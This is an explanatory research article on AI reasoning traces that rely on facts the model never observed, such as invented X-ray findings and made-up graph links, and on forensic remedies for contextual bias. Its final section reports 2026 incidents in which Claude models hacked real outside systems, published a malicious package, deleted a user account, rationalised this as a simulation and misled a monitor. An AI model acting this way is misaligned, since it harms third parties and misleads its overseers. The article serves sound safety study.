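# Unobserved facts in AI reasoning traces, and what forensic science's safeguards against irrelevant context offer

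## What it means for a reasoning trace to use facts the model never observed

AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer sometimes base a conclusion on facts they could not have observed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, to interpret a chest X-ray and say whether anything was abnormal, but they attached no X-ray. GPT-5 replied with a report in the usual radiology format. The report listed a normal-sized heart, clear lungs, no fluid around the lungs and no visible sign of a collapsed lung, and gave an overall impression of no acute abnormality.

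The researchers left the image out on purpose, but an image can also go missing when an upload fails or a program that passes files between models drops one. Asadi and colleagues warn that a model may then carry on as GPT-5 did, without asking for the missing image. The doctor who receives the report has little reason to be suspicious, since it looks like a report on a real film. It may even be correct, because many people have normal chests. OpenAI has since moved on to newer models, but the behaviour was common in every model the group tested, from three companies.

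### What a reasoning trace is, and who reads it

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or an action. The practice of prompting models to write one dates from 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt included worked examples or just a request to think step by step. Companies later trained models to write traces without such prompts, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts.

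Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, give the mechanics in one line. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Write $S_0$ for the user's input, $S_k$ for all the text after $k$ steps, $M$ for the model and $\oplus$ for adding to the end. Then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Only the text so far carries over between steps, so everything the model does next depends on it. Once the model has written an invented fact such as "the lungs are clear", those words affect every later step in the same way as the user's own words. The formula has no separate term for information that came from outside the model.

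Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who can add one word every ten seconds and loses all memory after each word. The person would write whatever helps with the next step, possibly in private shorthand, and would omit much of the working. Someone who read the board later could easily misunderstand it. So a trace can be useful to the model and still explain the answer poorly.

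People read traces anyway. Developers want to know where a model went wrong, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores for final answers help little with this, since a right answer can come from memory or a shortcut. Reading traces was also the primary method in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examines how its models came to break into outside companies' systems during tests. Anthropic also took back part of its first account of those incidents because it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

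Users read traces to see how the model reached its answer, but they often see only a summary because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw text. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) notes that explanations often make a system seem more reliable even when they are wrong. Researchers can be just as trusting. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated the chain as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

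Finally, monitors are models or people that review another model's actions, with or without its reasoning trace. A monitor that sees the trace has some chance of noticing a bad plan behind a harmless-looking result, though that chance may be shrinking. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models and could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

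### Unobserved premises and their neighbours

An unobserved premise is a factual statement in a trace that the model relies on but could not have learned from its inputs or actions. Actions include using tools, so a coding model that writes "the test passed" has observed that result only if it ran the test. The model can also use general knowledge where the task allows it. A model that reads X-rays can state that fluid in the chest blunts the angle between the ribs and the diaphragm, but it needs the film to state that a particular patient's angle is blunted. If the film is missing, "the lungs are clear" is an unobserved premise even if it is true.

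Suppose a hospital's AI system reads a chest X-ray sent with a referral letter. Its reasoning can go wrong in four ways that are easy to confuse.

The system may invent an observation, as GPT-5 did. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage and distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model gets a detail of a real input wrong, for example by adding a nodule to a film it was given. In a mirage, the model describes a film it never received. Both errors put an unobserved premise in the trace. Mirages can be very specific. When asked to name the tissue on a microscope slide they had not been given, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both with the correct textbook features.

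The system may make an unsupported assumption about its situation, for example that the letter and the film belong to the same patient, or that a radiologist will check the report before anyone acts on it. This is also an unobserved premise, but probably harder to spot, because it doesn't look like an observation and will often be true. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target in a hacking exercise was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. Its instructions didn't state which systems it was allowed to attack.

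Information the system did receive can also sway its answer when it shouldn't. Suppose the film arrives, and the letter mentions that a senior consultant is certain of pneumonia. If that remark leads the system to report a doubtful shadow as pneumonia, the cause is task-irrelevant information, which is information, true or false, that an examiner does not need to judge the evidence by the accepted method. Because the system received the remark, the trace may contain no unobserved premise.

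The model might then justify the finding in its trace by the shape of the shadow and not mention the consultant, in which case the stated reason was not the actual cause. Barez and colleagues describe a test with a planted hint, where a trigonometry problem came with the words "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, using some made-up arithmetic, but an analysis of its internal workings indicated that the hint had produced the answer and the written steps had contributed little. Being swayed and hiding it are separate failures. A model that writes "I lean towards pneumonia because the consultant is sure" discloses the influence but is just as biased.

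None of this requires an intention to deceive. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates false claims about the world from false accounts of the model's own reasoning. It also points out that the same misleading sentence can come from habits picked up in training or from the pursuit of a goal. Readers therefore can't identify the cause from the sentence alone.

### Grounded is not the same as faithful

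A statement is grounded if a reader can trace it to an input, a tool result or knowledge the task allows. A trace is faithful if it shows what actually led to the answer. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, draw much the same line between "context faithfulness" and "process faithfulness", and note that a step can have either one without the other. (Their version of groundedness is stricter. Their tasks supply everything the model needs, so bringing in outside knowledge counts as an error.)

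Suppose a referral letter says "no fever", but the model writes that the patient has a fever and infers an infection from it. The trace isn't grounded, because the letter contradicts it, but it is faithful if the supposed fever did drive the conclusion. In a second case, a film does show a shadow at the base of the left lung, and the model describes it accurately and reports pneumonia. If the answer came from the consultant's remark in the letter, the trace is unfaithful even though every statement in it is grounded.

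Researchers define faithfulness differently. Barez and colleagues call reasoning faithful only if it is also procedurally correct, which might exclude the fever example. Nwadike and colleagues treat faithfulness and validity as separate targets. This narrower sense of faithfulness is more useful for telling these failures apart.

The shadow example is hard to detect because nothing in the text is wrong. *Mirage Probes* (2026) studies a closely related case, in which a model has the image but may be answering from cues in the question. The method compares the model's response to the image and question together, $M(x, q)$, with its response to the question alone, $M(\emptyset, q)$. This is a removal test, which runs a model again without one of its inputs to see whether its answer or description depended on that input. If the description barely changes, the image probably had little effect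 on it. But a model could use the image when it has one and make a lucky guess when it doesn't, so *Mirage Probes* treats the comparison as a proxy.

Groundedness and faithfulness therefore call for different evidence. A reviewer who has the model's inputs and a log of its tool use can check groundedness line by line. Checking faithfulness generally requires changing something and running the model again, or examining its internals. A correct answer doesn't establish either property. In the GRACE test set, 49.5% of the traces with at least one ungrounded or wrongly inferred step still reached the right answer. Pham and colleagues deliberately chose traces on which automated judges disagreed, so the figure for ordinary traces could be quite different. Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch anything. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness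 and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for either faithfulness or monitorability is not, by itself, evidence for the other.

### The examiner who has heard about the confession

A fingerprint examiner is about to judge whether a suspect left a print found at a crime scene when a detective tells her that the suspect has confessed. The confession may change her judgment of the prints. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) calls this contextual bias, a shift in the judgment of the same evidence caused by task-irrelevant information. The paper describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed some of their past decisions after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

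It may seem odd to call a confession irrelevant. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* gives a test that explains why it is irrelevant to the examiner. Let $E$ be what she observes in the two prints, $H$ the hypothesis that they have the same source and $A$ the hypothesis that they have different sources. A piece of context $C$ is task-irrelevant if

$$p(E \mid H) = p(E \mid H, C) \quad \text{and} \quad p(E \mid A) = p(E \mid A, C)$$

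A confession makes $H$ more likely, but it doesn't change how the ridges would look if the same finger left both prints, or if two different fingers did. Both equations therefore hold for the confession. They fail for the fact that the print came from a curved surface, because curvature can change how a print looks, so the examiner should have that information. The confession still matters to the court, but the court will hear it separately, and will count it twice if it has also influenced the examiner towards a match.

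This is very close to the consultant's remark in the referral letter, so forensic procedures are an obvious place to look for remedies. Because the examiner's context is usually real and supplied by other people, a laboratory can appoint a case manager, a person or program that sees the whole case and decides what the examiner receives, and when. The case manager keeps the confession from the examiner, and could keep the consultant's opinion from an AI system in the same way. The big difference is that a model may also invent its own context. A case manager can't withhold invented context, so withholding information can solve only part of the model's problem.

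Holding items back could also make the rest of the problem worse, because it creates more gaps like the missing film that GPT-5 replaced with an invented one. Telling the model about the gap might help. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy was lower in most categories than when it got the same questions without the notice. They interpret the drop as the model switching to a more cautious way of answering. This evidence is indirect, because they compared accuracy and not how often the model made up an image.

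Human examiners also sometimes see things that aren't there. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to a fingerprint on a bag of detonators connected with the Madrid train bombings. He spent two weeks in custody. Spanish police identified the print as another man's. In a 2006 review, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the examiners had let details in Mayfield's known prints suggest features in the murky Madrid print "that were not really there". This resembles an invented observation, but real material prompted it, so a change in procedure could address the cause. The Inspector General recommended that examiners document what they see in the crime-scene print before they begin the comparison. GPT-5 received only a request to interpret an X-ray, and a case manager can't withhold the request itself.

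## Facts that models supply without having observed them

Models often describe an image that a question mentions, even when no image is attached. Asadi and colleagues tested this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories that range from brain scans to licence plates. They sent each question as text, with no image or other instructions. They then used GPT-5 to check whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and counted an answer that did neither as a mirage. The models they tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Some answers were oddly precise. For example, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate number and a crowd of exactly 98 people.

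Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef had seen signs of this earlier. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), they reported that Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta, tended to produce imagined content when it had no visual information.

Small additions to the prompt made mirages more common. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence in the data, a common kind of instruction in evaluations, most of them produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rate sharply. The companies' chat products detected missing images more often than their APIs, which let programs call a model directly, but the attachment line removed that advantage. A hospital's automated system would probably use an API and might well add both kinds of text, so the higher rates are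 probably a better guide to how often it would produce mirages.

The findings that models invent can be alarming. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that a message had one attachment, attached nothing and asked for a final diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of image, including chest X-rays, heart tracings and photographs of moles. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment came up often. They conclude that medical mirages lean towards disease. I would be cautious about applying this to other settings, because they tested one model, asking for a "final diagnosis" invites a disease, and patients who have scans are more likely than average to be ill.

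Newer models still do this. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) paired each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same type and a wrong image of another type, so three quarters of the inputs couldn't support an answer. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 76% of these without expressing uncertainty, Kimi K3 92% and GPT-5.4 97%. These figures are probably too high, because the judge looked only for uncertainty and would also have counted an accurate description of the wrong image. When the prompt asked the models to classify the image as well as answer, the same three wrongly accepted only 15%, 16% and 24% of the unusable inputs. So capable models can often detect an unusable image if the prompt asks them to check. Weaker models improved much less, and one accepted every input.

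*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models, including still newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 1,116 science questions without the images. Only 9.2% of the responses said that a necessary image was missing. Some of the other 90.8% were not mirages, because some Claude runs contained refusals, and a model can sometimes answer from the text of a question without claiming to see an image.

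### Right answers without the image

Models also score well on tests of image understanding when they don't have the images. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 61.5% on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, and about 44% when the images were removed, so it kept 71% of its accuracy.

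Luck accounts for part of this. MicroVQA questions have up to five options, so random guesses would get about 20% right. On the yes-or-no questions in VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, they would get about half right. Some medical questions also include enough case history for a good doctor to infer the diagnosis without the image. Still, GPT-5.1's score without images was about double what chance would give.

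The wording of the questions seems to give a lot away. The group took a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading models, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On questions held back from training, it beat every leading image model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This model had no way to process an image at all. (The group also proposes a way to clean such questions out of benchmarks.)

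Hidden cues might also explain why GPT-5.1 did worse after a notice that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, a college-level test in 30 subjects, accuracy was higher without the notice in 23 subjects, higher with it in five and equal in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that is explicitly guessing relies on obvious clues, whereas one that proceeds as if it had the image also uses subtler patterns in the question. But the notice both disclosed that the image was missing and included a request to guess, so the experiment can't show which of these lowered the scores.

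### Why the trace doesn't reveal a missing image

When a model answers without the image, its trace often leaves out the cues that led to the answer and instead describes an image that would support it. Asadi and colleagues saw no difference between these descriptions and the ones models wrote with a real image. Even the text-only model's explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. They conclude that a trace alone can't show that the model used an image. If a model is about as likely to write "the left lung base is hazy" without an image as with one, a reader can learn almost nothing from that sentence about whether the model had an image.

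The group seems to have compared the descriptions mainly by reading them. *Mirage Probes* offers a rough check. It reworded each question four times and looked for pairs of wordings where the model answered one nearly the same way with and without the image, but said it couldn't answer the other without the image. It then trained a simple word-frequency classifier to tell which kind of wording had produced each with-image response. The classifier was right 52% of the time for Qwen3-32B-VL and 65% for the much smaller Ovis2.5-2B, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. A better reader might do better, but the difference isn't obvious from the text.

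The models' internal activations carried a somewhat stronger signal. Simple classifiers trained on the activations were right 61% of the time for the Qwen model and 72% for Ovis. Accuracy rose to 77% and 92% when the classifiers used the change in activations between the runs with and without the image. These higher figures are less impressive because the researchers had also assigned the labels by comparing those two runs.

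*Mirage Probes* also proposes, as a hypothesis, that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. In the other, it ignores the visual side and answers from the text. The main evidence is that the classifiers worked best on VQA-RAD, where the question text contains few clues to the answer and nearly all the questions that produced mirages seemed to need the image. On the other two benchmarks, only about half of the questions that produced mirages seemed to need it. But the classifiers did not improve when trained separately on questions that seemed to need the image and questions that didn't, and nobody has yet altered the activations to see whether the answers change. If the hypothesis is right, removing textual clues from questions would reduce only the second kind of mirage.

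### Real images with a part missing

A model can also report seeing something that is missing from an image it was given. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, took 118 photographs and erased one expected part from each, such as a drain hole. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the original photographs, the models found the part 93% to 98% of the time. On the edited ones, they answered "not visible" only 44.1% to 75.4% of the time. Some models said that something was hiding the part or that it was outside the frame, and others described details of the missing part.

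The ranking of the models can be misleading, because describing a missing part as "clearly visible" is arguably a worse mistake than describing it as "hard to see". Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last, but it described the missing part as "hard to see" in 40% of cases and "clearly visible" in only 16%. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored slightly better overall but described the part as "clearly visible" in 52% of cases.

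Guo and colleagues also gave the models a simulated report from an object detector that had failed to find the part. When the report came before the model's answer, scores changed by between −4 and +17 percentage points. When it came after a first answer, Qwen 3.5 Plus improved from 48% to 74%, but eight of the ten models gained less than 10 points or got worse. The researchers see this as resistance to correction. I think that is only partly fair. Real detectors miss things, and the two they tested missed parts in the original photographs, so a model has some reason to discount a report that the part wasn't found. Tools for cropping and adjusting the image made little difference for the three models that had them, and more reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2.

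Asadi and colleagues would class these errors as hallucinations because the model was given an image. They matter here because the model had the evidence and still reported what such objects usually look like. The test used only 118 hand-picked images, so it shows that leading models make these errors, but not how often they make them with ordinary photographs.

### Invented facts in text

It is easier to prove that a model invented a fact when the prompt contains every fact the task requires. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, asked reasoning models whether four colours were enough to colour a small network of points so that no two linked points shared a colour. The prompt listed every link. The models' traces sometimes cited links that weren't on the list, and an extra link can make a solvable puzzle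 impossible.

DeepSeek-R1 gave 39 responses that wrongly called a puzzle impossible when the prompt presented it as a maths problem. In 33 of them, it had invented links that would have made that answer correct. The proportion varied a lot, and was 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini on its low reasoning setting.

The invented links might have been a symptom of the errors and not their cause, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that didn't depend on reading traces. Because models most often invented a link between the last two points in the numbering, they built solvable puzzles that this link would make impossible. Almost every model made more errors on these than on similar puzzles that would stay solvable with the link. This is good evidence that the inventions changed the answers, at least in these models from 2024 and 2025.

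Heyman and Zylberberg suspect that models don't properly separate the prompt from their own earlier text. This would fit how models produce text, but the researchers didn't test the idea.

A model can also change the facts it recalls from training to suit an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models and one pretrained baseline pairs of questions where one answer should be yes and the other no, such as whether one place is south of another and the reverse. Sometimes a model gave both questions the same answer and adjusted its reasoning to fit, for instance by giving the same film different release dates. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres to argue that a river in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, saying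 that "south of" had no real meaning for places so far apart.

The task allows general knowledge, so a release date that the model supplies isn't necessarily an unobserved premise. But if the date changes when the order of the question changes, at least one of the answers isn't knowledge.

The researchers counted a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general tendency to answer yes or no to that type of question. Under this strict standard, the share of the 4,834 pairs that counted ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. A larger budget raised Claude's rate slightly, partly because the model invented reasons to answer questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

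*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) found a related problem when a request is hard to satisfy. Niimi asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Much of the best-known work in computer science appeared at conferences, so the journal-only rule excluded many obvious answers. The prompt required every field to be filled in and gave no option to answer "I don't know".

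With reasoning turned off or set to its minimum, the models mostly ignored the rule and listed real conference papers or preprints. With more reasoning, they followed the rule more often, but they also made up more papers and presented more conference papers and preprints as journal articles. This table shows Niimi's results, with each column covering 250 references.

| | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
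|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper that breaks the journal rule | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper falsely presented as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Number of invented papers | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |
| Number of fully accurate references | 140 | 166 | 158 | 123 |

In one case, a model attributed a well-known conference paper to an IEEE journal and supplied a volume, issue and page numbers. Niimi argues that the model must have learned the true source because the paper is so widely cited. That is plausible, but the study didn't examine the reasoning traces, so it can't show that the model recalled the right details and then changed them. Overall, GPT-5.2 gave more fully accurate references with reasoning than without it. An altered reference is harder to catch than an invented one because a quick search will find the paper.

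### Where the inventions may come from

One explanation is that language alone predicts answers so well that models learn little about when they need the evidence. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, put this in terms of the training objective. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the correct answer. Training penalises the model according to how improbable it finds the correct answer. The lowest average penalty for a model that uses the image is $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains given both the question and the image. For a model that ignores the image it is $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is

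$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

which is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose that 10% of the films behind a question show pneumonia and that the film always settles the matter. Using the film then saves about 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if half the films showed pneumonia. The more predictable the answers, the less a model gains from looking.

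They also argue that ordinary training data never pair a question with a missing or wrong image, so training doesn't correct whatever the model does in that situation. They suggest that the model responds as if it had the most likely image for the question. This might also explain the lean towards disease, since images tend to be collected because they show something noteworthy.

To test this, Ahmed and colleagues retrained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different mixtures of examples. The examples with blank or wrong images taught it to decline to answer. For each kind of unusable image, the table gives the share of answers that a judge classed as mirages. It also gives how often the model wrongly failed to answer when the image was valid.

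| Training examples added | Blank image | Wrong image, same type | Wrong image, other type | Valid image wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

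The second row is the most worrying for anyone adapting a model to a specialist task, because further training on valid images made mirages much more common. Part of this may come from learning to give short answers, since telling the original model to answer directly raised its overall mirage rate from 45% to 90%. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images didn't fix the problem. It needed examples in which the image itself was blank or wrong.

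I think these results support the point about missing training examples better than the point about predictable answers. The researchers also tried a training stage that taught the model to match questions to the right images but not to decline. On its own, that stage left mirages as common as before or made them more common in nearly every model. It wasn't quite the method their theory describes, so this isn't a clean test. The judge also counted more mirages than human raters did, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the exact percentages.

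In the same family, the original models' mirage rate also fell with size, from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 28% at 72 billion. The full mixture, however, made the model decline more than a fifth of valid images. The remaining errors were mostly on wrong images of the right type and were most common for chest X-rays, so another patient's X-ray is among the hardest mistakes for such a model to detect.

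A different explanation is that the model settles on an answer early and then writes reasons for it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a test for this, in which researchers cut the trace off partway and check what the model would answer at that point. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test after every sentence. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its predicted answer at some point in only 32% of queries. It wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its answer last changed.

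This shows that models write much of their reasoning after the answer is settled, but not that the reasoning is false. A student who sees the answer at once can still write a correct proof. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason not to equate late reasoning with false reasoning. It reports that answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning were most common when the model had a strong initial leaning, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when the leaning was weak.

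The reversed questions provide more direct evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues found that a model's activations partly revealed its lean towards yes or no before it wrote any reasoning. The changed release dates also look like reasons chosen to fit an answer. But a question's word order might affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then determine the answer. The researchers consider this less likely but haven't ruled it out.

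The last explanation is that training rewards correct answers regardless of how the model reached them. A model that describes a likely image and answers correctly then gets the same reward as one that examined the actual image. Asadi and colleagues suspect something like this, and *Mirage Probes* points specifically to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour was rewarded. Neither study tested this explanation by training a model.

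Other results bear on the idea only indirectly. Niimi compared reasoning settings within the same models, not different rewards. Arcuschin and colleagues found contradictory answers in 3.25% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, which was not trained as an assistant, and in 2.09% for the related Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which was. Training on human preferences therefore can't be the only cause of such contradictions. Ahmed and colleagues showed that teaching a model to decline reduces mirages, but they used worked examples, not rewards. A direct test would train two copies of one model by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, some with the evidence removed. One copy would be rewarded only for correct answers, and the other also for saying that the evidence was missing.

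## Assumptions about the situation that justify an action: the 2026 Claude incidents

A model can also act on a false assumption about its own situation. In 2026, Anthropic found that four of its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. In their traces, the models mostly treated these systems as part of the test.

Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration in the exercises, which an outside company had built, gave them internet access. The prompts didn't specify which systems were in bounds. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models.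 The table summarises Anthropic's description of the incidents.

| Model | What it did | What its trace assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public source of most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model got into a security company's database | The internet it had reached was a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped after recognising a real company | The internet was a replica, and nearby systems were other competitors' targets |
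| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data from a real company and deleted a user's account | The real company was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside machine and read one person's personal information | The machines belonged to the exercise |

The models' belief that they were in a simulation came from the prompt, so it was at first grounded, though false. It became an unobserved premise when they applied it to things the prompt didn't mention. For example, when security companies' scanners installed Mythos 5's package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

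### The account Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered the first three incidents and attributed them mainly to operational failure. According to the report, Claude believed the real systems were simulated, and the prompt made that belief arguably reasonable. Anthropic was also encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three models, stopped when it realised its target was real.

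The July report already contained some reasons for doubt. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

In September, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what Claude believed. It had based the claim on the model's own statements, and explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. It now sees two problems. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic is most worried about Mythos 5, whose talk of a simulation also misled one of the company's monitors.

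The internal research model's decision to stop, which looked encouraging in July, may have been lucky. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff. Until METR publishes its findings, most of the published analysis of these four incidents comes from Anthropic.

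### The same evidence, one piece at a time

Anthropic's main experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. Researchers showed each tool output from the incident (the result of running a command or opening a web page) on its own to a fresh instance of Mythos 5 and asked whether it was evidence of a real or simulated system. The fresh instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In its reasoning trace during the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address the question in the other 27%.

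The gap was smaller for the internal research model, which spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether its internet was real. Fresh instances judged that 66% of the evidence from this period pointed to a real internet, while in its original trace the model had judged that 31% did. It had treated 38% as a sign of simulation and 24% as ambiguous.

Anthropic concludes that the models' context biased how they read the evidence. But the researchers asked the fresh instances a direct question, whereas the models in the incidents commented only when they happened to. For Mythos 5, missing comments explain little of the gap, because it still treated less than 2% of the outputs as real when the 27% it didn't comment on are left out. However, some of its comments, such as calling a payment page "simulated", were passing descriptions rather than considered judgments. The internal research model's figures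 are more comparable because it was already debating the question and took a position on all but 7% of the evidence.

The fresh instances also hadn't seen the original prompt, with its false statement that the setting was a simulation. A rational reasoner would have given that statement some weight. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that a system is real, $S$ the hypothesis that it is simulated, $P$ the prompt and $D$ a tool output. By Bayes' rule,

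$$\frac{p(R \mid D, P)}{p(S \mid D, P)} = \frac{p(R \mid P)}{p(S \mid P)} \times \frac{p(D \mid R, P)}{p(D \mid S, P)}$$

Suppose a real system is four times as likely as a simulated one to produce a certain output. After seeing that output, a reasoner who started with even odds should be 80% sure the system is real. A reasoner who had read the prompt, and so started with only a 1% chance that the system is real, should end at about 4%. Neither has made a mistake, even though they disagree, so the gap between 79% and 1% doesn't prove bias.

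This defence gets weaker as evidence builds up. After four independent outputs of that strength, the reasoner who started at 1% should be about 72% sure that the system is real, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. But the outputs weren't independent, because anyone simulating the internet would try to make all of it look real. The July report also noted that hacking exercises often include realistic details. Even so, a reasoner who trusted the prompt could have written "this looks real, but the prompt says otherwise", and Mythos 5 almost never did so in its trace.

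Anthropic also paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points during the task and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. By action 250 the figure had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. These results are harder to explain away because the model had the prompt and was answering a direct question. As signs of a real internet accumulated, a rational reasoner should have become more worried.

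Mythos 5's own earlier text may have caused the drop, since the model had written many times that the internet was simulated. The evidence for this is mixed. On long tasks, the system periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary to save space. Acknowledgements of possible harm fell almost to zero after the first summary but rose to about 40% after the second.

Mythos 5's answers also changed without any new evidence. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to between 1% and 2% when the researchers asked why it was going ahead. Overall, when it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked this question, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7% of the time. It also admitted possible harm more often if the researchers said that the operators wouldn't read the answer (27% of the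 time, compared with 13%).

### What stopped the models

Anthropic also edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points to see what would change their behaviour. In one test, the researchers went back to just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates. The share of traces in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of replays, the same as without the added signs.

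Mythos 5 changed its behavior when the evidence left no doubt that the system was real, which counts against the possibility that the simulation was never the real reason for the attack and the trace was unfaithful. After the researchers added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica, it never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Mythos 5 seems to stop only when it is almost certain that it would do harm. If so, correcting its reading of the evidence wouldn't be enough, because it also accepted too much risk of harm.

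A premise in a reasoning trace can determine what a model does, even if someone else put it there. The researchers replayed the internal research model's run from the point where it had recognised a real company, and wrote the start of its next piece of reasoning themselves. The model backed off in every replay when they wrote that the company was real, in 14% of replays when they wrote a neutral opening, and in none when they wrote that the internet was simulated.

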